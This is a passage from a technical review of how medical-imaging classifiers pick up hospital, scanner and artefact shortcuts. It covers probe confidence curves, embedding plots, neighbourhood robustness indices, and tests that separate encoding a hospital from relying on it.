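The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert images, half of them diseased. They then trained other networks on the same images after adding an artefact that perfectly predicted the label. One artefact was faint random noise over the whole image, to imitate the effect of a scanner. The others were a small square in a fixed position and a square in a random position, to imitate hospital tags and medical devices. All three artefacts made the network more confident than the one trained on clean images. The excess confidence was extreme in the earliest layers with noise, but small until later layers with the squares.

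They stopped training early based on the score on a validation set in which the artefact was equally common among sick and healthy patients. With this balanced set, the excess confidence was weaker in DenseNet-121. It was much clearer when the validation images had the same link between artefact and disease as the training images. Internal validation sets usually share that link, so the curves may be more informative there than with a balanced set.

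### Training with a clean teacher

The same paper also tests a remedy. The researchers first train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the artefact. They then train a "student" on the rest of the data, using a loss that penalises both wrong answers and disagreement with the teacher at each layer:

total loss = cross-entropy + sum over layers of KL(student's probe ‖ teacher's probe)

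The penalty raises the student's loss when it makes very confident predictions at a layer where the teacher, which was trained on data without the artefact, still makes uncertain ones.

The researchers measured reliance by comparing sensitivity on diseased test images where the artefact matched the training pattern with sensitivity on those where it conflicted. The table gives the difference in sensitivity on CheXpert when the artefact perfectly predicted the label in training. The teacher had 20% of the original training images.

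| Artefact | Clean training data | Ordinary training | Teacher at final output only | Teacher at five inner layers and output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.131 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.377 |
| Square, fixed position | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.079 |
| Square, random position | 0.015 | 0.991 | 0.424 | 0.032 |

A gap of 1.000 means the network detected every diseased image that fit the pattern and none that conflicted with it. Correcting only the final output left most of that gap for noise and the fixed square, but correcting the inner layers as well removed most of it for all three artefacts. On MIMIC-CXR images, which came from a different hospital and had no added artefact, the students had AUCs of 0.733 to 0.763, compared with 0.737 for the network trained on clean CheXpert data and 0.461 to 0.688 for ordinary training on the altered data.

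The benefit was smaller when the artefact was a weaker cue. At 75% prevalence, the gap for noise was 0.445 with ordinary training and 0.364 with a teacher, a difference well within the variation between runs. The teacher's data also had to be very clean. Performance got noticeably worse when just 5% of the teacher's diseased images contained noise or a fixed square.

The researchers also tried pushing every inner probe towards 50% instead of using a teacher. AUC on the altered CheXpert images was 0.64 to 0.68 with this approach, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 with a teacher. It also makes monitoring harder, because it suppresses the early confidence that the developer could otherwise use as a warning.

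### Real shortcuts in MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues tested confidence curves on naturally occurring shortcuts. MedCLIP is a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its ResNet-50 image network and trained 17 linear probes to detect disease, one after each of the network's 16 blocks and one at the end.

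On NIH images, confidence was low for every group through the first 13 blocks. From block 13, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for patients without it. Among the patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see this as consistent with the late rise that Boland's team found for squares.

The evidence for a drain shortcut is weaker than it looks. Most of the divergence is between sick and healthy patients, which would also happen if the later layers were recognising the disease. Confidence also doesn't show which answer a probe favours. If a probe treats drains as a sign of disease, a healthy patient's drain will raise the predicted probability of disease, which can move it towards 0.5 or away from it. Plotting the average predicted probability would settle the question. Another network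 produced the drain labels for healthy patients, and three of the five images that the researchers singled out in a manual check showed a drain despite a "no drain" label.

The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. This gap is much smaller than the one in Murali and colleagues' model (0.94 to 0.74), but the two seem to have been measured differently. Murali and colleagues used the same healthy patients for both scores. If Pedersen and colleagues had done the same, their overall AUC would have been the weighted average of the two scores, about 0.830, but it was 0.839. They therefore seem to have compared patients with drains only with each other, and likewise for patients without. A drain can't help rank patients who all have one, so a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap, just as a within-hospital AUC can miss reliance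 on the hospital.

The scanner results come from PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital. For enlarged hearts, the curves were similar for the two scanner makers and showed no sign of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at block 3, which resembles the pattern for added noise. But the test set had only four pneumothorax cases from one of the makers, Imaging Dynamics, whose images also have an "R" marker in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the curves can't show whether any shortcut for pneumothorax was spread over the image or confined to one spot.

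Rare diseases also cause a problem for confidence curves. Only 0.4% of the PadChest training images showed pneumothorax. A probe that learned nothing from the images would do best by giving each one a probability of 0.004, which counts as a confidence of 0.496, almost the maximum of 0.5. Boland's team avoided this by using equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A developer whose model detects a rare disease should do the same when training the probes, or measure confidence as the distance from the disease rate instead of from 0.5.

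### When depth misleads

Probes detected drains in the initial layers of Murali and colleagues' network but only near the end of MedCLIP's. The networks and their training differ, but the probes may also contribute to this gap. Averaging can dilute a small cue, while an 8 × 8 grid preserves its rough position. Some of the late rise for squares and drains may therefore reflect what an averaging probe can detect rather than where the network first encodes the mark. Running both kinds of probe on the same checkpoints would test this.

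Prediction depth also depends on the training method. Baldock and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that doesn't reward confidence, and trained with a very small learning rate on the full training set at each step. The network then grouped images by class only in its last layers. A network trained this way could rely on an easy site cue without showing an early peak, so comparing depths between runs with different settings is risky.

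There is still little evidence about hospitals. Boland and colleagues used artificial cues in both papers, and the link between source and disease was much stronger in Murali and colleagues' two multi-source datasets than in most pooled hospital data. Only Murali and colleagues report how depth changed from epoch to epoch. The published confidence curves all come from networks that had finished training, so we don't know how early in training they would reveal a problem.

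Even a clear early peak may be harmless. Baldock and colleagues found that answers reached in early layers were more likely to be correct, and more consistent between training runs, than answers reached late. A model may need only a few layers to detect a large pneumothorax or a very enlarged heart. To separate these cases from shortcuts, a developer could ask a radiologist to grade how obvious the disease is in each image, without seeing the model's output. The developer could then look for early answers on the subtle cases.

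Images that the network classifies early but wrongly are also worth checking. Baldock and colleagues describe a group of images that "look like a different class", which a network classifies early, consistently and nearly always incorrectly when they are not in its training set. For example, the network classified birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes. In the two-hospital example, it might classify a sick patient from B as healthy for a similar reason. If the early mistakes are mostly missed disease at one hospital and false alarms at another, the developer has a specific shortcut to test.

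## What can embedding plots and neighbourhood measures show across epochs?

A developer can look for site signal by checking which validation images are close together in the network's representation space. If an image's nearest neighbours come mostly from its own hospital, whatever their diagnosis, site signal is strongly shaping the representation. Two-dimensional plots show this quickly and sometimes reveal an unlabelled artefact. But they distort distances, so measures computed from the full representations are better for tracking changes between epochs. Researchers have tested most of these measures only on finished models, and using them during training extends that work.

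### How t-SNE and UMAP make a plot

A representation may contain 1,000 numbers or more, and a plot has room for two. A common method for reducing them is t-SNE, which tries to keep each image next to its nearest neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. For each image i, t-SNE converts the distances d to all the other images into probabilities that add up to 1:

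p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² ÷ 2σ_i²) ÷ sum over all other images k of exp(−d_ik² ÷ 2σ_i²)

Close images get high probabilities, and distant ones get probabilities near zero. t-SNE adjusts the width σ_i for each image so that the probability always covers roughly the same number of neighbours. The user chooses that number, called the perplexity.

Next, t-SNE averages p(j | i) and p(i | j) to get one weight for each pair of images. It places a dot for each image and gives each pair of dots a weight proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + squared distance on the plot). It then moves the dots step by step to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of weights. The divergence increases a lot when close neighbours end up far apart, but only a little when distant images are misplaced.

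UMAP similarly links each image to its nearest neighbours in a weighted network, which the UMAP project calls a "fuzzy topological structure". It then searches for a flat layout whose network is as similar as possible to the original.

### Colouring the same images by hospital and by disease

Neither method needs labels, so the developer colours the dots afterwards. At each checkpoint, the developer plots the same validation images twice with the dots in the same positions, coloured once by hospital and once by disease. The most useful layer to plot is again the last one before the disease output.

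As with a site probe, each hospital's images should include the same share of diseased patients. Otherwise, a network that had learned only about disease would appear to group images by hospital.

In a good sequence of plots, sick and healthy patients separate over the epochs and the hospital colours stay mixed within each group. In a bad one, the images form a cluster for each hospital, the clusters become more distinct, and sick and healthy patients remain mixed inside them. The images may also form four groups, one for each combination of hospital and disease status, which means the network encodes both, but the plot can't show which one its predictions depend on. A more specific warning sign is that healthy patients from A, the hospital with more disease, drift towards the sick patients while healthy patients from B do not.

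Plots can also reveal an artefact that is missing from the records. In *Self-supervised Visualisation of Medical Image Datasets*, Nwabufo, Böhm and colleagues (2024) trained a network to place images directly on a two-dimensional map, without diagnostic labels. On breast-cancer tissue patches, opposite corners of the map had different shades of violet, which the researchers attribute to different staining times. This kind of map shows structure in the dataset rather than in a disease model, so a developer could make one before training the model.

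### Why a sequence of plots can mislead

The quantity that t-SNE minimises depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring the plot does not change it. A cluster's location depends on the dots' starting positions, which are often random. A cluster on the left at epoch 5 may be on the right at epoch 6 even if the representations have barely changed.

Cluster sizes also mean little. An image in a tight group gets a small σ_i and one in a loose group gets a large σ_i, so the two groups can look about the same size on the plot.

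The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. Suppose two images from the same hospital are always a distance of 1 apart, and two from different hospitals are always 2 apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20, so the hospitals are barely separated. But in the formula for p(j | i), the added 100 multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels out, so t-SNE draws the same plot. Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. They also altered a copy of a real single-cell genetics dataset so that its clusters were much weaker, but its plot was still nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

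Small changes to the data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all almost equally far apart, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different plots. In another test, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. Distant outliers often appeared inside a cluster in the plot, so an image with a very unusual artefact might not stand out. A developer should therefore use the same images at every checkpoint and repeat each plot with several perplexities and random starts. A pattern that appears under only one setting is probably a product of the method.

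### Keeping the plots aligned

The simplest fix is to start each layout from the dots' final positions at the previous checkpoint. This prevents most of the arbitrary flips and lets readers follow individual images, but it doesn't make distances more meaningful.

Putting every checkpoint into one ordinary t-SNE plot works poorly. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a small network trained on handwritten digits for 300 epochs. Each dot was one hidden unit (a part of the network that computes one number of a representation) at one epoch. The plot preserved 96% of a unit's ten nearest neighbours among its own copies at other epochs, but only 6% of its ten nearest neighbours among the other units at the same epoch. It therefore mostly showed each unit's history and gave little indication of which units were alike.

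Their own method, M-PHATE, builds a graph that links similar units within an epoch and links each unit to itself across epochs, then plots the whole graph at once. It kept 95% of neighbours across epochs but only 26% within an epoch, which is still much better than t-SNE. The rate at which units changed on the plot had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in validation loss, compared with −0.04 for t-SNE.

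M-PHATE plots units, so it needs adapting to show patients. Each dot could instead represent an image at one epoch. Alternatively, the dots could still represent units, each coloured by the hospital whose images activate it most, much as Gigante and colleagues coloured units by digit. Neither option has a published test on hospital data.

AlignedUMAP is closer to what a developer needs, because it follows the same items through a series of maps. The UMAP documentation suggests using it to see how the voting positions of members of the US Congress shift, since many of them serve several terms. To follow training, a developer would link each image's embedding at one checkpoint to its embedding at the next. AlignedUMAP can add new maps as data arrives, so the developer can use it before the run finishes.

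*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also shows the model's decisions. At each checkpoint, it trains a small network that converts representations into plot positions and back. The conversion back lets it colour the background by the class the model would predict at each point, with white along the boundary. If the dots are coloured by hospital, a developer could watch healthy patients from one hospital move into the "diseased" region.

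Yang and colleagues keep the maps continuous by measuring what share of an image's nearest neighbours stay the same from one epoch to the next, and training the maps to move an image less when that share is high. A developer can also compute this share without drawing the maps. A sudden drop means the representations reorganised at that point in training, so it is a good point at which to save more checkpoints.

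### Silhouette score by hospital

The silhouette score measures how tightly images group by hospital. For one image, let a be its average distance to the other images from its own hospital, and b its average distance to images from the nearest other hospital:

s = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The score for a checkpoint is the average over all images. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the hospitals overlap. In the example with added distances, the score falls from 0.5 before the change to 0.015 after it, a drop that the t-SNE plots cannot show. Grouping the images by disease instead of hospital gives a second score to plot beside the first.

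The silhouette score can be misleadingly low if a group has several parts. On Nwabufo and colleagues' maps of breast tissue, a vote of the 15 nearest neighbours identified cancer in 91–93% of patches, but the silhouette score was at most 0.05 because each class had split up by tissue type. A hospital with two very different scanners could get a low score for the same reason, so the score is worth computing by scanner too.

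*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) used the silhouette to compare eight finished models. Its 621 tissue slides came from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used different makes of scanner. The study averaged each model's patch representations to get one for each slide. With slides grouped by hospital, PLIP had the highest silhouette score, at 0.686, and KEEP the lowest, at 0.028. Models with higher scores tended to be worse at identifying the type of tumour. The score explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for a classifier that compares slides with class averages, and 35% for one that learns which patches matter. But PLIP was also trained on images collected from Twitter, so site signal may not be the reason it did badly.

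Meseguer and colleagues computed the silhouette on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot instead of the full representations. The score is therefore affected by the weaknesses of t-SNE, and the two datasets in the example above would get the same score. A developer can avoid this by computing the silhouette on the full representations.

### The Robustness Index

The Robustness Index compares how often an image's nearest neighbours share its biology with how often they share its hospital. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen introduced it in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of every image using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two representations and ignores their lengths. The index is then:

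R = (number of neighbours with the same biological class) ÷ (number of neighbours from the same hospital)

Both counts are totals over all images. If an image has 50 neighbours, of which 30 share its disease status and 40 share its hospital, that image alone would give 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A value below 1 means that hospital affects which images are close more than disease does.

A neighbour that shares both the disease status and the hospital adds one to the top and one to the bottom, which pulls the ratio towards 1 without showing which factor brought the images together. PathoROB, the benchmark that Kömen and colleagues used for their tests of 20 pathology models, leaves these neighbours out. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give its formula:

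RI = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and OS is the number with different biology from the same hospital. The index runs from 0 to 1. PathoROB excludes neighbours from the same slide, since they may be near-copies of each other.

The 50 neighbours in the example could divide up like this:

| | Same disease status | Different disease status |
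| --- | --- | --- |
| Same hospital | 25 | 15 |
| Other hospital | 5 | 5 |

The original index is still 0.75, but the PathoROB index is 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.25. Other divisions with the same totals of 30 and 40 would give a PathoROB index from 0 to 0.33.

The index expected by chance depends on the dataset. In de Jong and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen image had a 21% chance of sharing the cancer type and a 21% chance of sharing the hospital, so random neighbours would give an index of 1. With six equally represented hospitals and equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, random neighbours would give 3 on the original index and 0.83 on PathoROB's. An original index of 1.5 would then be half the chance value, and no reason for reassurance. Computing the index for two hospitals at a time, with balanced images, makes the chance values 1 and 0.5.

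### Results for pathology models

De Jong and colleagues tested ten finished models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Each cancer type came from a different organ, so the task also involved recognising tissue. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. On t-SNE plots, the patches generally clustered more clearly by centre than by cancer type. Phikon-v2 was the most extreme case, with a patch's position on the plot enough to identify its centre almost perfectly. When a nearest-neighbour vote on Phikon-v2's representations got the cancer type wrong, the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

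PathoROB covers 28 biological classes in three datasets, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested scored from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to do better.

Grisi and colleagues examined the same index on Camelyon, the PathoROB dataset of lymph-node patches, and found that it leaves out most of the images. PathoROB uses the number of neighbours whose vote best predicts the biological class, which was 11 here. For most patches, all 11 neighbours either matched the patch in both biology and hospital or matched it in neither, so the patch didn't count towards the score. Between 10% and 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different images.

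Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every image a score. It finds the five nearest SO images and the five nearest OS images, however far away they are, and compares their average distances:

CRoMa = (distance to OS − distance to SO) ÷ (distance to OS + distance to SO)

If the averages are 0.3 for OS and 0.2 for SO, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that images from the same hospital with different biology are closer than images from other hospitals with the same biology. The table shows six models that appear in both studies. The two indices are based on different tissue, so only the general pattern is comparable.

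| Model | Original index | PathoROB index on Camelyon | Patches that counted | Patches with CRoMa of 0 or below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 17% | 93% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.01 | 17% | 91% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.11 | 10% | 65% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.52 | 13% | 37% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.75 | 26% | 22% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 31% | 13% |

Even Virchow2 had thousands of patches whose embeddings reflected the hospital more than the biology. Training on pathology images did not guarantee a high PathoROB index. DINOv2-B, trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.56 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, though it was the least accurate at separating tumour from normal tissue.

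There is some evidence that these measures predict later losses in accuracy. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's representations while strengthening the link between hospital and label in the training data. Models with a higher PathoROB index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across the three datasets when the test images came from the training hospitals. CRoMa predicted the losses about as well.

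*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on whole slides with six models. The silhouette by hospital and PathoROB's version of the Robustness Index identified the same models as more robust. Most classifiers got much worse as the link grew stronger. KEEP was one of the two best models on both measures, but on one breast-cancer dataset, one type of classifier built on it averaged 54.8% balanced accuracy over the range of link strengths, the lowest of the six models and barely better than guessing. A good neighbourhood score therefore doesn't guarantee that classifiers built on a model will perform well on a particular dataset.

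### Hospital information that distances miss

Distances add up differences over every number in the representation, so a cue that affects only a few numbers may barely change them. Suppose a representation has 100 numbers, each varying between patients with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them is also 4 units higher at hospital A than at B. Two images from the same hospital are typically about 14.1 apart, and two from different hospitals about 14.7, so the silhouette score for hospital is only about 0.04. But a linear probe can use the shifted number alone to identify the hospital correctly 98% of the time. The last layer of a disease classifier could also use that number.

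In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) found a similar gap in skin-lesion models. The models learned to diagnose lesions from one public collection, ISIC 2018, while a second part of the training discouraged them from encoding whether an image came from ISIC or from another collection, PAD-UFES-20. Tran tested 13 finished networks that differed in random seed and in the strength of a further penalty meant to separate lesion information from context.

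Probes could still distinguish the two collections, with average AUCs of 0.72 to 0.82 depending on the probe and the penalty. Tran also tried five scores based on distance from the ISIC training images, assuming that images from the other collection would lie further away. Their AUCs averaged 0.40 to 0.42. An AUC below 0.5 means the PAD-UFES images tended to be closer to the training images than new ISIC images were, so the distances carried a little information about the source, but in the opposite direction from the one expected.

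These scores are designed to flag unfamiliar images, and they differ from a silhouette or a Robustness Index, neither of which Tran computed. Two hospitals can be equally far from the training images and still be far from each other. The result may also apply only to networks trained to hide the source. For one ordinary ResNet-50, the distance scores averaged 0.83 and a linear probe reached 0.998. In Grisi and colleagues' pathology models, which had no such training, the PathoROB index closely tracked how well a nearest-neighbour vote identified the hospital. A low neighbourhood score is least reassuring when the developer has tried to remove site signal. In that case, a site probe with the controls described earlier is the better check.

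### Using the measures during training

*Understanding and Visualizing Generalization in UNets* (Rajagopal, Madala and colleagues, 2021) is the closest precedent for tracking such measures over many checkpoints of a medical model. The researchers trained networks to outline the prostate on MRI scans from 973 exams, using four training losses and 120 checkpoints. They compared measures of how the representations clustered, how sharply the clustering changed between layers, and how well new scans matched a statistical model of the training data, aiming to predict how accurate the outlines would be on test patients without the correct outlines. None of the measures used hospital labels, so the study doesn't show that the method detects hospital-specific signal.

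Most of the evidence for the silhouette, the Robustness Index and CRoMa comes from comparing finished models. Grisi and colleagues say that CRoMa has not yet been shown to diagnose a single model. The Robustness Index does respond to further training. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised the PathoROB score by 0.048 to 0.366, but that fine-tuning was designed to reduce site signal. Nobody has shown that the index falls when an ordinary disease classifier starts to learn a hospital shortcut.

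A developer who tries it should keep the number of neighbours the same at every checkpoint. PathoROB's rule for choosing that number depends on how well the representations separate biological classes, which changes during training. The individual counts are also worth plotting, because the index can stay flat while the hospitals move apart. Here is an invented example with two hospitals and 50 neighbours per image:

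| Average number of neighbours | Epoch 1 | Epoch 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same disease status, same hospital | 26 | 46 |
| Same disease status, other hospital | 8 | 2 |
| Different disease status, same hospital | 8 | 2 |
| Different disease status, other hospital | 8 | 0 |
| Original index | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PathoROB index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours from the same hospital | 68% | 96% |

The network has become better at separating sick from healthy patients and at separating the hospitals. The two effects cancel in both versions of the index, and only the last row shows the growing site signal.

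## How can encoding the hospital be told apart from relying on it?

A site probe or a Robustness Index shows only what information a representation contains. A developer can test whether the model relies on that information by changing the image, the representation or the training data, but each test can mislead if its assumptions are wrong.

### Why encoding and reliance come apart

The last layer of most disease classifiers turns the final representation h into one number:

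s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and s is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. Suppose one of the numbers in h is always 5 at hospital A and −5 at hospital B. A site probe would identify the hospital every time. But if that number's weight in w is zero, it has no effect on the disease prediction. It therefore has no effect on the error either, so training wouldn't erase it.

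In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show how much encoding and reliance can differ. They froze RAD-DINO, a large network pretrained on chest X-rays, and trained only a linear last layer to detect pneumothorax. Their training set had 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, half from patients with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half from patients with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. A drain indicates treatment, not a particular hospital, but a site shortcut would work the same way.

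Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of last layer trained on balanced data. Both classifiers used the same frozen network, so a drain probe would have given the same score for both, even though they differed in how much they relied on the drain. The accuracies are rough because each test group had 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

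A disease model can also rely on hospital-specific signal when the probe score is low. Suppose hospital A stamps a facility code on 4% of its images and B never does, and nothing else distinguishes the hospitals. With equal numbers of images from each, the best possible site probe is right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The disease model could still give every image with the code a 95% probability of disease.

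### Changing how the image looks

The most direct test is to give an image the look of another hospital while keeping the patient's anatomy the same:

1. Choose validation images from each hospital, including both sick and healthy patients.
2. Make a copy of each image with the other hospital's markers, contrast, noise and compression.
3. Run both versions through the checkpoint and subtract one disease logit from the other.
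4. Repeat with an edit of similar size that carries no information about the hospital.

In the earlier two-hospital example, 40% of A's patients and 5% of B's have the disease, which correspond to logits of −0.41 and −2.94. A model that fully adjusted for the hospital's disease rate would therefore raise its logit by 2.54 when an image from B was edited to look like one from A. If the edit raises a patient's predicted probability from 5% to 20%, the logit rises by 1.56, or about 61% of the full adjustment.

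DeGrave and colleagues ran a simple version of this test when they swapped left and right markers, as described earlier. They also swapped random patches, which served as the control in step 4. Image generators can make more elaborate edits, such as redrawing one chosen area.

The test assumes that the edit changes the site signal and nothing else. Removing visible artefacts may not remove all of that signal. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared images from two photoacoustic machines of the same model, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting ultrasound. After the researchers filled in data from broken sensors, reduced noise and aligned the depth of the skin, a measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, where 0 means no dependence. But a classifier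 could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0, and with 0.98 from patches of tissue only 3 mm across.

A developer should run a separate hospital classifier on the edited images. If the classifier still recognises the original hospital, an unchanged disease score is only weak evidence that the disease model doesn't rely on the hospital. If the score changes, the control edit helps rule out the possibility that the disease model was reacting to an unnatural-looking image.

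### Masking parts of the image

A developer can also cover part of an image and see whether the model still detects the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained separate DenseNet-121 models on full images, images with the lungs covered, and images showing only the lungs, then tested each model on every version.

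For all five conditions, the models trained on full images did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they were close to guessing or worse for some conditions, including pneumonia. Models trained and tested on images in which a rectangle covered the lungs and the area immediately around them still had an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple model using only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia.

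A model's success on images with the lungs removed is more informative than its failure on images of isolated lungs. It may fail on isolated lungs because it has never seen such images. Unfamiliarity can't explain success without the lungs, so other parts of the image help predict the label. Some of those parts may be medically relevant, since the heart lies outside the lung masks and fluid around the lungs can extend past their edges.

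Results were more reassuring for photographs of the back of the eye. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Models trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.44 for models trained and tested on images with the disc covered by a rectangle.

Masking shows which regions a model can use, but it doesn't identify the cue. PadChest comes from one hospital, so Sourget and colleagues' results are evidence of shortcuts in general, not of a hospital shortcut. Masking also works poorly when site signal covers most of the image, as it did in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

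### Removing the site direction

Another option is to edit the representation. If v is the site direction, scaled to length 1, a developer can remove it like this:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The disease logit then changes by −(w · v)(h · v). This is quick to compute at every checkpoint, but the result depends on how the developer finds v.

Fel and colleagues found a drain direction by subtracting the average representation of patients without drains from that of patients with them. They used 600 separate radiographs, balanced so that disease did not predict the drain. Removing this direction closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0%. A training penalty that grew with the direction's effect on the output also closed most of the gap. This is good evidence that the ordinary classifier had relied on the drain.

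They also looked for shortcuts without using drain labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations into simpler features, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. A language model then rated how likely each feature was to represent something other than evidence of pneumothorax. The features it flagged included drains, electrode leads, text markers and image borders. Penalising the directions built from these features matched or beat balanced training in several cases. Text and borders can also identify a hospital, so the method might find site cues that nobody has recorded.

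Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, got a very different result when they removed a direction from a model's representation. They trained the model to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on data in which the patient's sex almost perfectly predicted the label. Its worst-group accuracy was about 26%, which suggests heavy reliance on sex. But removing the direction that a linear probe used to predict sex barely changed the model's predictions. Achara and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's use of sex did not depend on any single direction in the representation.

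Another possible reason is that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the average difference between hospitals. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a hospital and a correlation of 0.8 between them. On average, the first is 2 units higher at hospital A than at B, and the second is 1 unit higher. The disease layer uses only the second number, with a weight of 1, so the disease logit is on average 1 higher at A. The best linear site probe subtracts part of the second number from the first to cancel their shared noise, which gives v = (0.89, −0.45). Removing this direction from the representation increases the hospital's effect on the disease logit from 1 to 1.6.

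Removing the difference between the hospitals' averages avoids this problem but creates another. If a developer calculates the averages only from patients without the disease, the removal always makes those patients' average disease logit equal at both hospitals, even if A's patients originally scored higher because they had other lung problems. The developer should therefore check whether accuracy improves in the worst group or at a held-out hospital, since the removal doesn't guarantee either improvement. Removing the same number of random directions is a useful control.

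### Measuring the overlap

Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, compare the weights of a disease classifier with those of a scanner probe built on the same representation. They first keep only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the training images. They then compute the cosine similarity:

overlap = (w · v) ÷ (length of w × length of v)

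A value of 0 means the two sets of weights are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way.

Wong and colleagues tested this on fetal ultrasound images, where the main task was to identify which of four standard views an image showed. A probe for the scanner on the trained network had an AUC of 0.914, but the weights for predicting the view overlapped little with those for predicting the scanner. The overlap stayed low when they trained the network to predict the scanner as well, which raised the scanner AUC to 0.997. They then removed images so that most examples of each view came from one scanner. The overlap rose noticeably in the network trained only on views and much more in the one that also predicted the scanner.

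High overlap doesn't show whether the view classifier uses scanner information or the scanner probe uses the view. Either is possible because scanner and view now predict each other. Balancing the scanner probe's training images, as described earlier for site probes, would make the probe less likely to use the view.

The researchers also examined SA-SonoNet, a model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights overlapped strongly with those for birth weight and only weakly with those for the scanner. They conclude that the model didn't use scanner shortcuts. But its weights also overlapped moderately with those for pixel spacing, another acquisition property, which the model receives as an input. This weakens the evidence that the model ignores how the images were acquired.

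The hospital can also have a large effect when the overlap (cosine) is low. If w has length 2, the hospitals' average representations are 10 apart, and the overlap between w and that difference is only 0.1, the hospital still shifts the logit by 2, which multiplies the odds of disease by 7.4. Overlap with a probe's weights can even have the wrong sign. In the two-number example, it is −0.45 even though being at hospital A raises the disease logit. The shift in logits is therefore more informative than the overlap.

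### Retraining without the link

A test that takes more compute is to train the same network again on data in which every hospital has the same disease rate. If the original model does worse than the retrained one on a balanced test set, the link between hospital and disease in the original training data probably caused the difference.

Bender and colleagues varied the strength of the link between machine and disease. They trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, from photoacoustic images of the calf. Each training set had 96 people, with 48 scanned on each machine and 48 diseased in total, so the correlation between machine and disease equals the difference between the two machines' disease rates. The table gives AUCs from their supplement for one direction of the link. Results for the other direction were broadly similar.

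| Correlation in training | Disease rates at the two machines | AUC, same correlation in test set | AUC, no correlation | AUC, correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 75% and 25% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% and 12.5% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

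If the test set has the same link between machine and disease as the training data, the most biased model looks perfect. The biased models' sensitivity and specificity also differed between machines, while those of the model trained without the link did not differ significantly. For comparison, disease rates of 40% and 5% at two equally large hospitals give a correlation of 0.42 between hospital and disease.

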